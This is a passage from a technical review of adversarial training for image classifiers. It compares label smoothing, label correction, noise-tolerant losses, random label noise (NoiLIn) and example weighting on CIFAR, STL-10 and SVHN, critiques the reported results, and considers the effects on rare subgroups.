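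and the other $C-1$ classes share the remainder equally. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the hardest picture's label gives 50% to the recorded class and 5.6% to each of the others. A picture of about average difficulty, with $s_i = 0.2$, keeps 90%, and the easiest keeps its original label.

The table compares this with removing the hardest 10% of pictures and with smoothing every label equally. It gives clean accuracy / robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack for a Wide ResNet with PGD training. The STL-10 dataset has larger photographs and only 5,000 labelled training pictures.

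| Dataset | No change | Hardest 10% removed | Equal smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19% / 51.80% | 86.44% / 52.56% | 86.96% / 51.99% | 87.13% / 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88% / 27.36% | 62.28% / 28.05% | 63.02% / 27.67% | 62.95% / 29.33% |
| STL-10 | 66.95% / 33.12% | 66.75% / 33.15% | 66.90% / 32.05% | 66.16% / 34.75% |
| SVHN | 92.96% / 35.20% | 92.68% / 40.87% | 92.65% / 38.44% | 92.94% / 42.01% |

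On CIFAR-10, both kinds of smoothing take almost the same total probability away from the recorded labels, but smoothing all labels equally raises robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 for proportional smoothing, which concentrates on hard pictures. Lee and colleagues also used the same difficulty scores to reduce each picture's weight instead of softening its label. That gave 86.1% clean and 53.2% robust accuracy, both lower than with proportional smoothing, as one would expect if the label used in training matters as well as the weight each picture gets.

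The method doesn't depend much on how one measures difficulty. EL2N, the ordinary loss and consistency scores from standard training all gave gains of 0.9 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. Strengthening the smoothing by lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cut clean accuracy from 87.13% to 85.2% without improving robustness.

Lee and colleagues also offer a theorem that the best amount of smoothing is proportional to difficulty, but their proof doesn't establish this. They minimise a sum that is linear in each $\lambda_i$, with every $\lambda_i$ confined between 0.5 and 1, so the minimum lies at the limits. Under their model, the best choice is therefore to leave an example's label alone if its robust feature is stronger than its memorised one, and otherwise to set the label to fifty-fifty, which in a two-class problem amounts to removing the example. The experiments support proportional smoothing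 better than the theorem does, and it makes sense as a hedge when nobody can tell which examples belong in which group.

### Correcting labels

Proportional smoothing spreads the probability it removes over all the other classes. The label calibration of Dong, Liu and Shang can move it to one class, because it mixes the recorded label with the predictions of a network that has already been adversarially trained. Suppose this network gives an apple mislabelled "plate" an 80% chance of being an apple and a 10% chance of being a plate. If the prediction and the recorded label are weighted equally, the new label is 55% plate and 40% apple. If the prediction gets 80% of the weight, the new label is 64% apple and 28% plate, which in effect corrects the error.

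The same calculation applies to a real plate that looks like an apple, where it introduces an error. Calibration also requires training two networks. It nearly eliminated robust overfitting on three datasets, but these have few or only moderate numbers of wrong labels, so most of the benefit presumably came from softening labels that were already right.

### Tolerating wrong labels

Some datasets have far more label errors than CIFAR-10. In *Nrat*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite rates of 8% to 38.5% for real-world data. Their method, noisy-robust adversarial training (NRAT), leaves the labels unchanged and uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong ones.

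The idea relies on losses whose values for all $K$ possible labels add up to a constant $A$, whatever the network predicts. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and each wrong class is equally likely. The expected loss for a picture with true label $y$ is then

$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(A - L_y) = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L_y + \text{constant}.$$

Some loss functions add up to the same constant over all possible labels, whatever the network predicts. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, spread evenly over the other classes, the expected value of such a loss is 0.56 times the loss on the true label plus a constant. The noise weakens the training signal, but on average the same network minimises the loss as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Cross-entropy does not add up to a constant in this way, so the result does not apply to it.

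NRAT modifies TRADES by replacing the cross-entropy on clean images with the sum of two losses. The first is the cross-entropy divided by its total over all possible labels. The second is proportional to $1 - p_y$, so it is bounded. If the second loss is scaled to have a maximum of 1, its gradient with respect to the recorded label's output is about a hundredth of cross-entropy's when the network gives that label a probability of 1%. Training therefore does little to make the network fit labels to which it gives a very low probability. NRAT also makes the stability term symmetric in the clean and attacked predictions.

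The guarantee is weaker when label errors confuse similar classes, because it then requires a classifier with almost no error. No network comes close to that on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so Chen and colleagues apply the new loss only to clean images. They tested the method with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint / the end of training.

| Wrong labels | TRADES | NRAT |
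|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.77% / 54.77% | 46.32% / 47.27% |
| 20%, random | 54.67% / 37.99% | 55.38% / 48.70% |
| 40%, random | 45.68% / 24.47% | 49.00% / 47.15% |
| 20%, between similar classes | 50.68% / 48.10% | 53.08% / 48.55% |
| 40%, between similar classes | 47.67% / 38.91% | 49.62% / 37.42% |

Some of these numbers look wrong. NRAT appears nine points more robust with 20% random errors than with none. TRADES's final accuracy of 54.77% is higher than its 53.92% under a weaker attack. NRAT combined with another technique reaches 57.80% with 20% random errors and 60.68% with 40%, although networks of this size usually reach only about 50% with correct labels. Chen and colleagues also used different starting learning rates at different noise rates, which makes the rows harder to compare.

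NRAT's advantage over TRADES with 40% random label errors is large enough to be credible despite these doubts. TRADES's robust accuracy collapses by the end of training, while NRAT's does not. The gap also appears under PGD attack, where TRADES ends at 26.12% and NRAT at 48.88%. TRADES also loses clean accuracy late in training, falling from 75.80% to 60.23%. With correct labels, however, NRAT seems less useful than TRADES, and with 40% of labels swapped between similar classes, it ends slightly behind.

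### Adding wrong labels on purpose

*NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) improved adversarial training by adding label errors rather than correcting them. At the start of each epoch, the method restores the original labels, gives random wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images, and then runs ordinary adversarial training. The share starts at 5% and is multiplied by 1.1 whenever robust accuracy on a held-out set begins to fall, up to a maximum of 60% for PGD training. Reaching that maximum takes 27 increases, so it happens only if robust overfitting persists.

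This is consistent with the evidence that wrong labels do harm, because that evidence concerns labels that stay wrong throughout training. If a picture of an apple is permanently labelled "plate", the network sees that label in every epoch and eventually fits it. With NoiLIn at a rate of 30% and ten classes, the picture is labelled "apple" in seven epochs out of ten on average, and given any particular wrong label in only one out of thirty. The network can't fit labels that keep changing, and the correct label remains its best guess. The changing labels also prevent it from becoming fully confident about any training picture, as softening does.

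On average, NoiLIn's changing labels are equivalent to smoothing every label equally, but the results differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using the same schedule for the amount of smoothing as for the amount of noise. At its best checkpoint, a ResNet-18 reached 48.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with smoothing and 48.74% with NoiLIn. By the end of training, accuracy had dropped to 45.23% with smoothing but only to 47.93% with NoiLIn. The randomness itself therefore seems to prevent robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it makes the training data more varied, but acknowledge that they can't fully explain the effect.

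The effect of a wrong label also depends on where it is used. If the attack uses it but the network still learns from the correct label, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls. An attack designed to make a picture of an apple look less like a "plate" may well leave it easy to recognise as an apple, so the network trains on pictures that aren't really adversarial.

NoiLIn can help even when a dataset already contains label errors. It beat plain adversarial training at every rate of existing random noise that Zhang and colleagues tried, up to 50%. But it can't repair those errors, because an apple mislabelled as "plate" still has that label more often than any other unless the added noise is extremely heavy.

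### Which gains survive stronger attacks

The next table shows each method's change in robust accuracy relative to plain adversarial training, in percentage points at the best checkpoint. The weaker attack is PGD, or an attack by Carlini and Wagner for NoiLIn. The stronger is AutoAttack, or Adaptive Auto Attack for proportional smoothing. MAIL is another method that gives more weight to pictures near the decision boundary.

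| Method | Dataset | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | CIFAR-10 | +1.7 | −11.1 |
| MAIL | CIFAR-10 | +1.8 | −5.2 |
| Memorisation weights | CIFAR-10 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| BAT, $\alpha = 1$ | CIFAR-100 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Proportional smoothing | CIFAR-10 | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| NoiLIn | CIFAR-10 | +2.5 | +1.4 |

Giving more weight to images near the decision boundary can apparently make a model look more robust under PGD than it is. GAIRAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.46% under PGD but only 41.39% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues report that a simple attack, which rescales the network's outputs, exposes the same problem. Rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, but it alters the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack can find error-causing input changes that PGD misses.

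GAIRAT does not always reduce robustness to AutoAttack. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, it scored 23.8%, about the same as the 23.6% for plain adversarial training. These experiments differed in network, dataset and choice of checkpoint from those in which GAIRAT did worse, so it is hard to say why the results differ. MART's lead over plain adversarial training shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that MART did better than TRADES under PGD (59.05% to 58.46%) but worse under AutoAttack (52.19% to 54.08%).

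Proportional smoothing can also inflate robustness as measured by PGD. On SVHN, it raised PGD accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack rose by less than seven points. Lee and colleagues note that this looks like gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 gain is more trustworthy because accuracy also rose by about one point under an attack that uses no gradients.

The methods that discount or soften hard examples thus still show real but small gains. Memorisation weights have the best statistical support, with five training runs and a spread of about 0.2 points. Their fairest test is with TRADES, because it already trains on clean images and the weights are therefore the main change. Adding them to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.00% to 55.60%. BAT's gain of 0.7 points is much less certain, particularly because Xu and colleagues report the settings that worked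 best.

These methods add nothing to the finished network, so AutoAttack can test it like any other. An attacker who knows how the example weights affected training might still be more effective than AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained with memorisation weights withstand the rescaling attack better than those trained with other weighting methods, but they leave attacks designed against their method to future work.

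### Extra and generated data

Robust networks improve when they train on extra pictures, including unlabelled ones that another classifier labels and artificial ones from an image generator. The labels on these pictures may be wrong, so discounting or softening suspect examples can still help, but the gains tend to be smaller than without the extra pictures. With a million generated pictures, proportional smoothing raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.26% to 57.81%, about half the gain it gave TRADES without generated pictures. Softening only the generated pictures' labels gave 57.62%, and softening only the real ones gave 57.35%.

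Memorisation weights kept more of their benefit with extra unlabelled images, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 59.41% to 60.70%. With extra data, NoiLIn reached 91.11% clean and 59.91% robust accuracy, compared with 89.69% and 59.53% for an earlier method. This comparison is loose because the earlier method's figures come from a public leaderboard, not a matched training run.

Chen and colleagues tried NRAT on a million generated pictures. On 1,024 held-out pictures, clean accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.66%, while robust accuracy under PGD was 49.02%, compared with 49.41% without NRAT. With so few held-out pictures, the difference in robust accuracy is too small to be meaningful, but the gain in clean accuracy is probably real.

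### The cost to rare subgroups

A method can raise overall accuracy while getting worse at rare kinds of picture. Few of these studies check for this, but Xu and colleagues do. At $\alpha = 1$, BAT's clean accuracy on atypical pictures is 6.8 points higher than early stopping achieves, but 3.8 points lower than continuing training to the most accurate checkpoint achieves.

Lee and colleagues report that proportional smoothing raised robust accuracy from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the other five, so the easy classes didn't gain at the expense of the hard ones. But class averages mostly reflect ordinary images. An unusual cat that is the only one of its kind in the training set gets one of the softest labels, and the averages can't show whether the network still learns to recognise others like it.

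The risk to rare examples should be greatest for methods that rely on the network's own predictions. NRAT largely ignores labels that the network confidently predicts are wrong, and calibration replaces them. This helps with a mislabelled apple but could discard the correct label of the only plate of its kind. NoiLIn treats all pictures alike, but its noise may still do more harm to rare ones. If an apple is briefly labelled "plate", the network can still learn from thousands of other apples, but it has no similar pictures to learn from when an unusual plate is mislabelled. Memorisation weights should do less harm, since they give extra weight to the clean version of an unusual picture. Testing these methods on Xu and colleagues' atypical pictures would show which ones protect rare subgroups.
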